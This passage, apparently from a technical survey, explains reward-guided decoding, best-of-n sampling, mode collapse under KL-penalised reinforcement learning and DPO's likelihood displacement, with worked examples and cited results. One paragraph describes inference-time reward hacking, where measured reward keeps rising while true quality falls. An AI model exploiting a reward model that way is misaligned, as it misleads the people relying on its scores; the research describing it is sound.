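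Suppose the classifier predicts success rates of 0.2 after A, 0.1 after B, 0.9 after C and 0.5 after D. Multiplying these by the tokens' original probabilities gives 0.12, 0.03, 0.072 and 0.01. After normalization, A falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and C rises from 0.08 to 0.31. This formula is exact when exp(*R*/β) is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for all others.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to rewards of any size. Its "prefix scorer" predicts the average reward a partial text would receive if the reference model finished it. One way to train the scorer is to let the reference model write complete answers and use each answer's final reward as the target at every position. Another is to train each prediction to match the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities,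 so information about the reward spreads backwards from the end. During generation, the program either adds a multiple of each possible next token's score to its logit, or draws several blocks of tokens (for example, 32 tokens each), keeps the block with the highest score and continues from there.

The plain average is the right value if guidance stops after the current token and the reference model writes the rest. It is wrong if guidance continues throughout the answer, as Zhou and colleagues show with a small example. One token leads to a certain reward of 0.1, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 5 per cent of continuations and 0 in the rest. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so the plain average favours the first token. With β at 0.1, however, the exact value of the second token is 0.70, because guidance at later positions can steer the text towards the rare continuations that earn a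 reward of 1.

With rewards of only 0 and 1, the plain average can also exaggerate the difference between tokens. Suppose one token always leads to a right answer and another does so half the time. At a β of 0.1, the exact formula doubles the first token's odds against the second, while the plain average multiplies them by 148. This may explain much of what Zhou and colleagues found when they used a value model with 1 billion parameters to guide Meta's Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 69.1 per cent to 77.8 per cent with the plain average and to 78.4 per cent with the exact value. But the KL divergence from the reference model was 6.39 with the plain average and 2.65 with the exact value.

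### Scoring unfinished text

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of training a new scorer. At each position, the program appends each of the ten most likely tokens to the text and scores the unfinished results with the reward model. It multiplies each reward by a weight *w*, adds the language model's own score for the token, and either picks the token with the highest total or samples from a softmax over the ten totals. With *w* at 1.5, the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This is weak evidence of better answers, because the same reward model was used both to guide generation and to grade the answers.

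Reward models learn from complete answers. Their training compares only the scores at the ends of two answers, so it doesn't fix the scores at earlier positions. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may assign arbitrary rewards to partial texts. For example, a reward model may score "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but" as if it contained an error, when it is about to correct one. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, report that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers grew longer, and that they had to lower *w* to 0.4 to prevent this.

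One remedy is to write out a continuation for every candidate before scoring it. Transfer-Q does this for ten candidates at each position. In Xu and colleagues' test, it took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS, even though it wrote only 20 tokens of each continuation. Training the scorer on the beginnings of texts, as FUDGE does, takes much less computation during generation but gives noisy targets. If a good and a bad answer share their first fifty tokens, the same opening is labelled both good and bad. The right target is the average over many continuations, but most datasets contain only one or two. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains a model to score a partial text by the reward of its best possible completion, which the exact value approaches as β goes to zero. A scorer that is accurate on the reference model's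 texts may still fail on guided ones, so Zhou and colleagues also train theirs on text that begins with guidance and continues without it.

Xu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by building the reward out of token scores from the start. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities π_r, and it defines the reward of an answer as the sum of their logarithms:

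$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses the same preference pairs and nearly the same loss as an ordinary reward model, so the sum becomes higher for preferred answers. To generate each token, the program runs both models once, multiplies the base model's probabilities by π_r raised to the power 1/β, rescales the products so they add up to 1, and samples a token. Xu and colleagues prove that such sums can represent any reward, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Their token-by-token sampling is still an approximation, because the exact formula has another factor for the rewards of all possible continuations.

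With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM's answers to 300 prompts beat those of ARGS in 65 per cent of cases and lost in 26 per cent. The result was close to even, at 48 to 45 per cent, against the same base model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the weights on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens. When a reward model with 7 billion parameters guided a language model with 70 billion, it closed over 70 per cent of the gap between that model and its DPO-trained version.

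### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling draws *n* complete answers from the reference model, scores them all with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, so it needs no scores for unfinished text. In the four-token example with *n* = 2, the result is wrong only if both draws are wrong, so the success rate rises from 0.68 to 1 − 0.32², or 0.90. With ties broken at random, A is still 7.5 times as probable as C.

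| Method | Source of the score | What it scores | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Small classifier trained on beginnings | 200 candidate tokens | 200 classifier predictions per token |
| Controlled decoding | Value model trained on beginnings | Tokens or blocks | A scorer call per token, or several blocks for each one kept |
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model | 10 candidate tokens | 10 reward predictions per token |
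| GenARM | Language model trained on preference pairs | The whole vocabulary | One run of a second model per token |
| Best-of-n | Ordinary reward model | *n* finished answers | *n* answers and *n* reward predictions |

Best-of-n is closely related to the optimum π\*. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) describes a soft version, which draws one of the *n* answers at random with weights based on their exponentiated rewards, and which approaches π\* as *n* grows. The ordinary version has a KL divergence from the reference of at most

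$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), this bound is close to the true value when *n* is small relative to the number of possible answers, and can be very loose otherwise. The bound is 1.84 nats for 16 answers. Because it grows with the logarithm of *n*, moving 10 nats away would take at least 60,000 answers.

For small shifts, best-of-n is hard to beat on quality. Mudgal and colleagues tested controlled decoding on helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-by-token guidance helped little and choosing among blocks helped a lot, but neither matched best-of-n. With answer length as the reward, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 whole answers. Using Zhou and colleagues' value model to guide a single answer scored 78.4 per cent on school mathematics, while using it to pick the best of eight unguided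 answers scored 85.9 per cent. GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons, but best-of-16 did better when each was compared with GPT-4's answers using length-corrected scores.

A larger *n* also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as what happens past the point where true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. This definition covers any setting that strengthens the selection. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is optimal for the share of comparisons it wins, under mild conditions on the two models. They also prove that it remains open to reward hacking.

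### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guidance is necessary at every position. They trained value models on scored answers and applied them to Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each position, the program checked whether the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeded a threshold. If so, it scored the most likely candidates and adjusted their logits. Otherwise, it drew a token as usual. The test prompts covered harmful requests, general instructions and questions that invite common misconceptions, and a separate reward model graded the answers.

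In most settings, guiding about 20 per cent of the tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute. Results were usually best with between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens guided, and guiding more than that brought no gain or made the answers worse. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing the same number at random. The best entropy threshold was around 1 nat, just above the entropy of 0.95 nats in the four-token example.

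In a preliminary test on 100 general instructions, the results depended heavily on the scorer. With guidance at every token, ARGS lowered the average grade of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.81 to −9.57, while Hu and colleagues' value model raised it to 5.53. They had found that training a model to predict the final reward from every partial answer led to nearly uniform scores, so they required only the average prediction over an answer to match its reward. This lets the individual scores vary but does not determine them, and the evidence that they are useful comes more from the experiments than from the formula.

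In the comparison with best-of-8, Hu and colleagues ranked the eight answers with the same value model that guided the tokens. A reward model made for complete answers might have chosen better. The grader came from the same family as the reward model that produced the training scores, although GPT-4o's grades showed similar trends in a smaller check. The saving in computation does not include memory, because the value model has to run alongside the language model.

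### What happens to variety

Guidance avoids one way that training loses variety, because the amount it adds to a token's logit does not depend on how often the model draws that token. If A and C lead to equally good answers, an accurate scorer adds the same amount to both logits, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 7.5. Setting the guidance weight to zero restores the original distribution.

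However, scorers are not that accurate. If β is 0.1, overrating A by 0.2 multiplies A's odds against C by 7.4, and such errors can add up over many positions. Limiting the choice to ten candidates also removes every token ranked eleventh or lower, even if its continuations are good. The greedy version of ARGS gives the same answer to a prompt every time.

Few experiments have measured variety, and the two described here did not compare many answers to the same prompt, which a test for mode collapse would require. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets from the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets. FUDGE followed the rules of metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent for a fine-tuned model and none for the original. Distinct words made up 40 per cent of FUDGE's output and 35 per cent of the other two models', perhaps because the rules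 forced it to use less likely words. Khanov and colleagues also report more diverse text, but they counted repeated phrases within an answer and compared the result with greedy decoding.

Best-of-*n* gives less varied answers as *n* grows, even though the model does not change. Suppose a fifth of a model's metaphors for time are rivers, and the reward model scores every river slightly above everything else. Best-of-16 then returns a river 97 per cent of the time, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen drafts contains one. Most of the discarded drafts still use other images, so a program that showed the user several of them would recover much of the variety.

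## Why the training objective itself can favour a single answer

Under a KL penalty, the best distribution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*R*/β). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this known result to work out what a perfectly trained model would write, and conclude that it would often repeat one answer. If so, more data, exploration or computing power cannot prevent mode collapse, because a collapsed model best meets the objective its developers set.

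### The ratio between two answers

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels the constant *Z*. In logarithms, this leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers start with equal probability, only the last term remains. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the higher-scoring answer is then exp(100), or about 10^43, times as likely as the other at the optimum, so the model would almost never give the other one. Yet on the scale of a reward model like InstructGPT's, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5 per cent of the time.

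If two answers have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model at every β, as it was for A and C in the four-token example. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 tokens, in which the reference model made one right answer 15 times as likely as another. The trained model started with equal logits for all tokens and ended with the same 15-fold preference, so the penalty itself produced the imbalance.

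If both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two answers equally likely:

$$\beta = \frac{R(y_2) - R(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In another simulation, the more familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two answers are equally likely at a β of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained model favoured the familiar answer at a β of 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10.

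The same calculation works for the four-token example if C earns a reward of 1.1 and A a reward of 1:

| β | A to C in the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 0.05 | about 1 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 20 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 4 × 10^42 |

The two tokens' probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.04 and 0.08. A real prompt has thousands of acceptable answers with different rewards and starting probabilities, and no single β can balance them all.

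### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which puts the trained model first. Forward KL puts the reference model first. According to a common rule of thumb, reverse KL makes a model settle on one kind of answer (one "mode"), while forward KL makes it cover them all. Several researchers have therefore proposed using forward KL to counter mode collapse.

The rule comes from problems in which the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. If you fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this exercise with a distribution flexible enough to have two peaks, and reverse and forward KL each recovered both peaks. They expect large language models to behave more like the flexible distribution.

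A reward changes the problem again, because the model no longer tries to match the reference. With a forward KL penalty, the best distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their starting ratio here too. In the four-token example with β at 0.5, A gets 0.78, B 0.11, C 0.10 and D 0.007, and A is still 7.5 times as likely as C. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is not a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target, so one cannot assume that it inherits the covering behaviour.

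The direction of the KL penalty still affects how strongly probability concentrates when rewards differ. Take two answers that start at 0.5 each, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001. The better answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other with reverse KL, but only about 200 times as likely with forward KL. With forward KL, a user would almost always get the better answer, but the other would still appear about five times in a thousand samples.

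### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely in the optimum. For each batch of sampled answers, the program does the following:

1. It sets a threshold τ for a good answer. This can be a fixed number, such as 1 for a correctness check, or a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.
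2. Among the answers that reach τ, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, *z*.
3. It replaces the reward of every good answer *y* with

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

4. It leaves the other rewards alone and runs the usual training step.

The added term exactly cancels the difference in starting probability in the ratio formula. In the four-token example with β at 0.5, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 2.01. The optimal probabilities are then 0.48 each for A and C, 0.03 for B and 0.002 for D. After subtraction of the reverse KL penalty, a good answer's total score depends only on how often the current model gives it, and is lower for more common answers. MARA thus works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers.

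Giving every good answer equal probability is a strange goal if an "answer" means an exact text. Clumsy or eccentric texts that pass a correctness check far outnumber natural ones that do, so a model that fully reached this goal would mostly write clumsy or eccentric texts. The experiments did not have this problem, perhaps because a program can only raise the rewards of texts that the model samples.

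In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward for any correctly formatted reply. With ordinary training, all runs but one collapsed to a single number, regardless of β. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but some settled on 2. The ratio formula cannot explain a collapse to 2, because the optimum never favours the rarer of two equally rewarded answers. Something else during training, such as chance in the sampling, must have contributed.

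In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real user prompts with a learned reward model. They then drew ten answers to each test prompt, graded them with a different reward model and counted how many were distinct in substance. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group.

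| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the counts of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version is indistinguishable from ordinary training on that measure. The forward KL version has a clearer lead. Neither version restored the average difference in meaning between answers, which GX-Chen and colleagues measured by comparing their vector representations.

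The third test used a language model that writes molecules as strings of symbols. Its reward combined predicted binding to a protein, likeness to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 reward calculations, the established method REINVENT found 6,569 different molecules that scored at least 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. On a harder version of the task, which allowed only one type of chemical reaction and required a score of at least 0.85, REINVENT found 1,098 and MARA found 1,235. These gains are small compared with the effect of changing an ordinary setting. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled the weight that REINVENT puts on the reward, it found 1,488 molecules on the harder task, more than MARA found at any weight they tried.

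### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the fault in the average reward itself. Their analysis follows the probabilities during training instead of asking where they should end up. With separate scores for each outcome, the ratio between two outcomes *i* and *j* with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ changes at the rate

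$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

As before, A gains on C because A is more common, and a larger lead makes it gain further. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for any model that maximises average reward, and describe the ratio's growth as exponential.

The ratio of A to C grows exponentially only if the advantage stays constant. When all right answers receive a reward of 1 and all wrong ones 0, the advantage of a right answer equals the share of wrong answers, which shrinks as training succeeds. The ratio then still grows without limit, but only as a power of the training time. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, so this unlimited growth occurs only without the penalty.

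Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor that made common outcomes grow faster, and the logits then follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

In the four-token example the rewards sum to 2, so A's logit initially falls at a rate of 0.20 while C's rises at 0.84. The logits stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, here 0.5 each for A and C. This works well for rewards of 0 and 1 but less well for graded ones. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.1, the hundred together end up with 91 per cent of the probability.

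The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group. Suppose that six of eight answers reach outcome A, one reaches C and one is wrong, and that each correct answer earns a reward of 1. IPS-GRPO divides A's reward by 0.75 and C's by 0.125, which gives 1.33 and 8. After GRPO's normalisation, the C answer has an advantage of +2.60, each A answer has −0.29 and the wrong answer has −0.87. Training therefore lowers the probability of the A answers, even though they are correct, because A is common in the group. A lower limit on the estimated share keeps the rewards of rare outcomes from becoming too large.

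Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer, such as all the causal graphs that fit some observations. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on each type of puzzle and measured the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered:

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
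| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method well. The results also vary unevenly with group size. With the same lower limit of 0.2, the recovery rate for causal graphs was 17.6 per cent with groups of 4, 43.9 with 16, 25.6 with 32 and 42.2 with 64.

In the molecule experiments, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 molecules scoring at least 0.80, and REINVENT found 5,695. On the version with a single type of reaction, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. REINVENT had found 5,433 on GX-Chen and colleagues' version of that single-reaction task, which used a different protein and twice the budget, so the size of IPS-GRPO's advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

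IPS-GRPO needs a way to decide when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays. If the outcome is the final number in a mathematics problem, all correct solutions count as one, and the method does nothing to preserve different lines of reasoning. In a grid world where many paths led to each of two equally good goals, the method kept reaching both goals but settled on a few paths to each.

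### How much variety the optimum really loses

If training keeps the starting ratio between right answers, it preserves the variety among them, however much or little there was. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed as β approaches zero. In the four-token example, this "filtered" model gives A a probability of 0.88 and C a probability of 0.12.

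The exact optimum also cannot explain a common symptom of collapse, a drop in pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Several studies report that pass@k falls below the original model's value when *k* is large. But with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves, so pass@k could only go up. Training in those cases must have ended somewhere other than the optimum.

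Dymetman argues that collapse can occur because a real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training produces a different distribution. In a toy example with five outputs, three of them valid, one candidate distribution is valid 93 per cent of the time and closely resembles the filtered model. Another is valid 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on one output. When β is below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher because its five extra percentage points of validity outweigh its greater divergence from the reference. Lowering β to gain accuracy can therefore lead to collapse even though the ideal target is varied.

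Even if a network can represent the filtered model, the penalty favours it only slightly over a model that always gives the same answer. In the four-token example, the filtered model's reverse KL divergence from the reference is 0.386 nats, while a model that always chooses A has a divergence of 0.511. Both have a perfect average reward. At a β of 0.001, their objective values differ by only 0.000125, far less than the random variation in rewards from one batch to the next. Although the optimum is varied, chance and the advantage of common answers can therefore easily decide the result.

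*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a formal proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability could be 10^−43, and no user would ever see an answer that unlikely.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for learned reward models, which give slightly different scores to answers of similar quality. With such rewards, a small β specifies a target with almost no variety. For correctness checks, the formula shows that the objective does nothing to help rare right answers, and the further loss of variety must come from the training process.

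### KL penalties in practice

Many developers use a very small KL penalty or none. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a β of 0.001, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, omits the penalty. The ratio formula doesn't apply without a penalty.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples then kept falling until only one was left for each problem. A penalty preserved many paths but limited accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. This version of the policy gradient had no baseline, so it continued to reinforce whichever correct path the model sampled. GRPO makes no update from the reward when all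 answers in a group are correct, so the model should drift less towards a single path at that stage.

Programs also differ in what their "KL penalty" really does. They estimate the divergence from the tokens drawn, using *r*, the token's reference probability divided by its current one. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates, −log *r* and *r* − 1 − log *r*. Both give the right divergence on average, but training uses their gradients, which depend on where the program puts the estimate:

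| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added directly to the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log *r* | Correct reverse KL gradient; stable | Zero gradient on average; sometimes unstable |
| *r* − 1 − log *r* | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse of accuracy | Acts like forward KL at each token; stable |

GRPO uses the combination in the bottom right. Its formula is written with reverse KL, but the training step reduces the forward KL divergence at each position. GRPO models have still lost variety, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that forward KL alone doesn't prevent this loss.

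Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With both stable combinations, a lower β gave higher accuracy. At 0.05, the Qwen model scored higher with the correct reverse KL gradient than with GRPO's version, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject. The penalty was more useful when the model trained on answers from older versions of itself, as large systems often do to save time. Some of those runs became unstable without the penalty.

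Two other studies blame reverse KL more directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and database queries. Pass@k fell both with and without a reverse KL penalty, and the trained models could solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before. A method based on forward KL improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@k over GRPO. But besides changing the direction of the penalty, the method removed it from difficult problems and, on problems that the original model nearly always solved, trained the new model to reproduce the original's correct answers. The gains may come from this training on correct answers, which a forward KL penalty on every prompt would not provide.

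In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the best version of a mathematics model, from just before its accuracy on new problems began to fall, and continued training it with different penalties. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a β of 1 stopped the model from learning. As β rose, the reverse KL divergence from the best version fell sharply, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. This is what we would expect when a model abandons some of its earlier answers. In the four-token example, dropping C from the filtered model adds only 0.125 nats to the reverse divergence, while the forward divergence from the filtered model to the new one becomes infinite. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the penalty, added one correct answer from the best version to every group and adjusted the probability ratios to account for it, accuracy on new problems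 kept rising.

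## What happens when training pushes rejected answers down

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the optimum under a KL penalty without training a reward model or sampling new answers. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs. A rater has chosen the better answer in each pair, and DPO raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. DPO takes little compute and is popular, but it often makes the preferred answers less likely along with the rejected ones.

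### A loss that depends only on a gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the optimum π\* and solve it for the reward:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Any trained model is therefore the optimum for some reward, which its own probabilities determine up to a constant. InstructGPT's reward model learned from the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the constant β log *Z* cancels. Putting the rest into the same loss gives

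$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

The loss depends only on the expression in brackets, the margin. Suppose β is 0.1, and training leaves the preferred answer's log-probability unchanged while lowering the rejected answer's by 20 nats. The margin rises from 0 to 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer's log-probability dropped by 30 nats and the rejected answer's by 50, even though the preferred answer would then be about 10^13 times less likely than before.

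The gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with the same weight, βσ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If each answer were a single token and every logit could change independently, the preferred token would always gain. Each push also shifts the logits of all the other tokens, but these shifts are equal and opposite, so they cancel. In longer answers, they stop cancelling after the first token that differs, because from there on the model predicts each answer's tokens from different preceding text.

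### How a penalty concentrates probability

At a position that occurs only in the rejected answer, a penalty on one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, as in the policy gradient. In the four-token example, with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1, a penalty on D lowers D's logit by 0.98 and raises A's by 0.60, B's by 0.30 and C's by 0.08. The table shows the effect of penalising each of the four tokens separately.

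| Token penalised | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

When D is penalised, B and C lose probability even though they weren't penalised and their logits rise. They lose it because their logits rise by less than the probability-weighted average change of 0.44. D had almost no probability to lose, so most of A's gain of 0.087 comes from B and C. When A is penalised instead, it loses enough probability for all the other tokens to gain.

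In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a softmax layer on fixed features, the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. When that most likely token already has most of the probability, all the other tokens lose probability. The squeezing is generally stronger when the penalised token is less likely.

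Off-policy DPO, which uses answers that the model did not write, meets both conditions. A pretrained model's distributions are usually peaked, and a rejected answer written by a person or another model contains many tokens that this model would rarely choose. Training can also penalise the same token in every pass through the data. Five full steps against D bring A to 0.97, B to 0.025 and C to 0.003. DPO's shrinking weight would slow this.

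### Where the missing probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from 5,000 answer pairs in one of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, and then ran DPO on the same pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of answers that training never used, such as paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers, replies to other questions and random English sentences.

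During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answers' average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected answers widened as intended, but the log-probability of every tracked kind of answer fell, including the preferred ones and their paraphrases. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each preferred answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

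The highest-ranked tokens may not form a good answer, since they mostly reflect what the model favoured before DPO. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. With more supervised fine-tuning beforehand, the probabilities of the other answers fell faster, as the theory predicts, because the extra fine-tuning makes the distributions more peaked.

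To weaken the squeezing, the researchers fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. The rejected answers were therefore no longer unlikely when DPO began to penalise them. Before DPO, this model's answers won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary model's, as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO they won 69 per cent, or 60 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3 as the judge. After two more passes, these figures fell to 67 and 54 per cent. The method relies on the rejected answers being reasonable replies, as they mostly are in these datasets. It would be a poor choice for pairs in which the rejected answer is dangerous.

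### When the two answers are too alike

The preferred answer can lose probability even when both answers are single tokens, where the side effects on separate logits would cancel. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call any such fall in the preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B statements to agree or disagree with in one token, fine-tuned them briefly on the preferred token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. Averaged over ten prompts, the largest falls in the preferred token's probability included these:

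| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Fall in preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The fall in the top row is harmless because a lower-case "yes" is just as good an answer. In the other two rows, the rejected token means nearly the same as the preferred one, and probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

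The cause lies in the shared weights. DPO moves the network's final vector in the direction of the preferred token's row in the output matrix minus the rejected token's row. Suppose the preferred token "No" has the row (1, 0.2), the rejected token "Never" has (1, −0.8), and "Yes" has (−1, 1), where the first number represents disagreement. Subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" gives (0, 1), because the disagreement cancels out. Adding this difference to the final vector lowers the logit of "Never" by 0.8 and raises that of "No" by 0.2, but it raises that of "Yes" by 1. The odds of "Yes" against "No" more than double, although no training example contained "Yes". The update also changes the rows themselves, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

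For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the final vectors *h* that the model produces along the way:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^w_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h^l_{k'}\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

where *w* marks the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. They sorted preference pairs by this score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred answers lost, and in the groups with low scores the preferred answers gained. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, an earlier suggestion, did not predict the losses.

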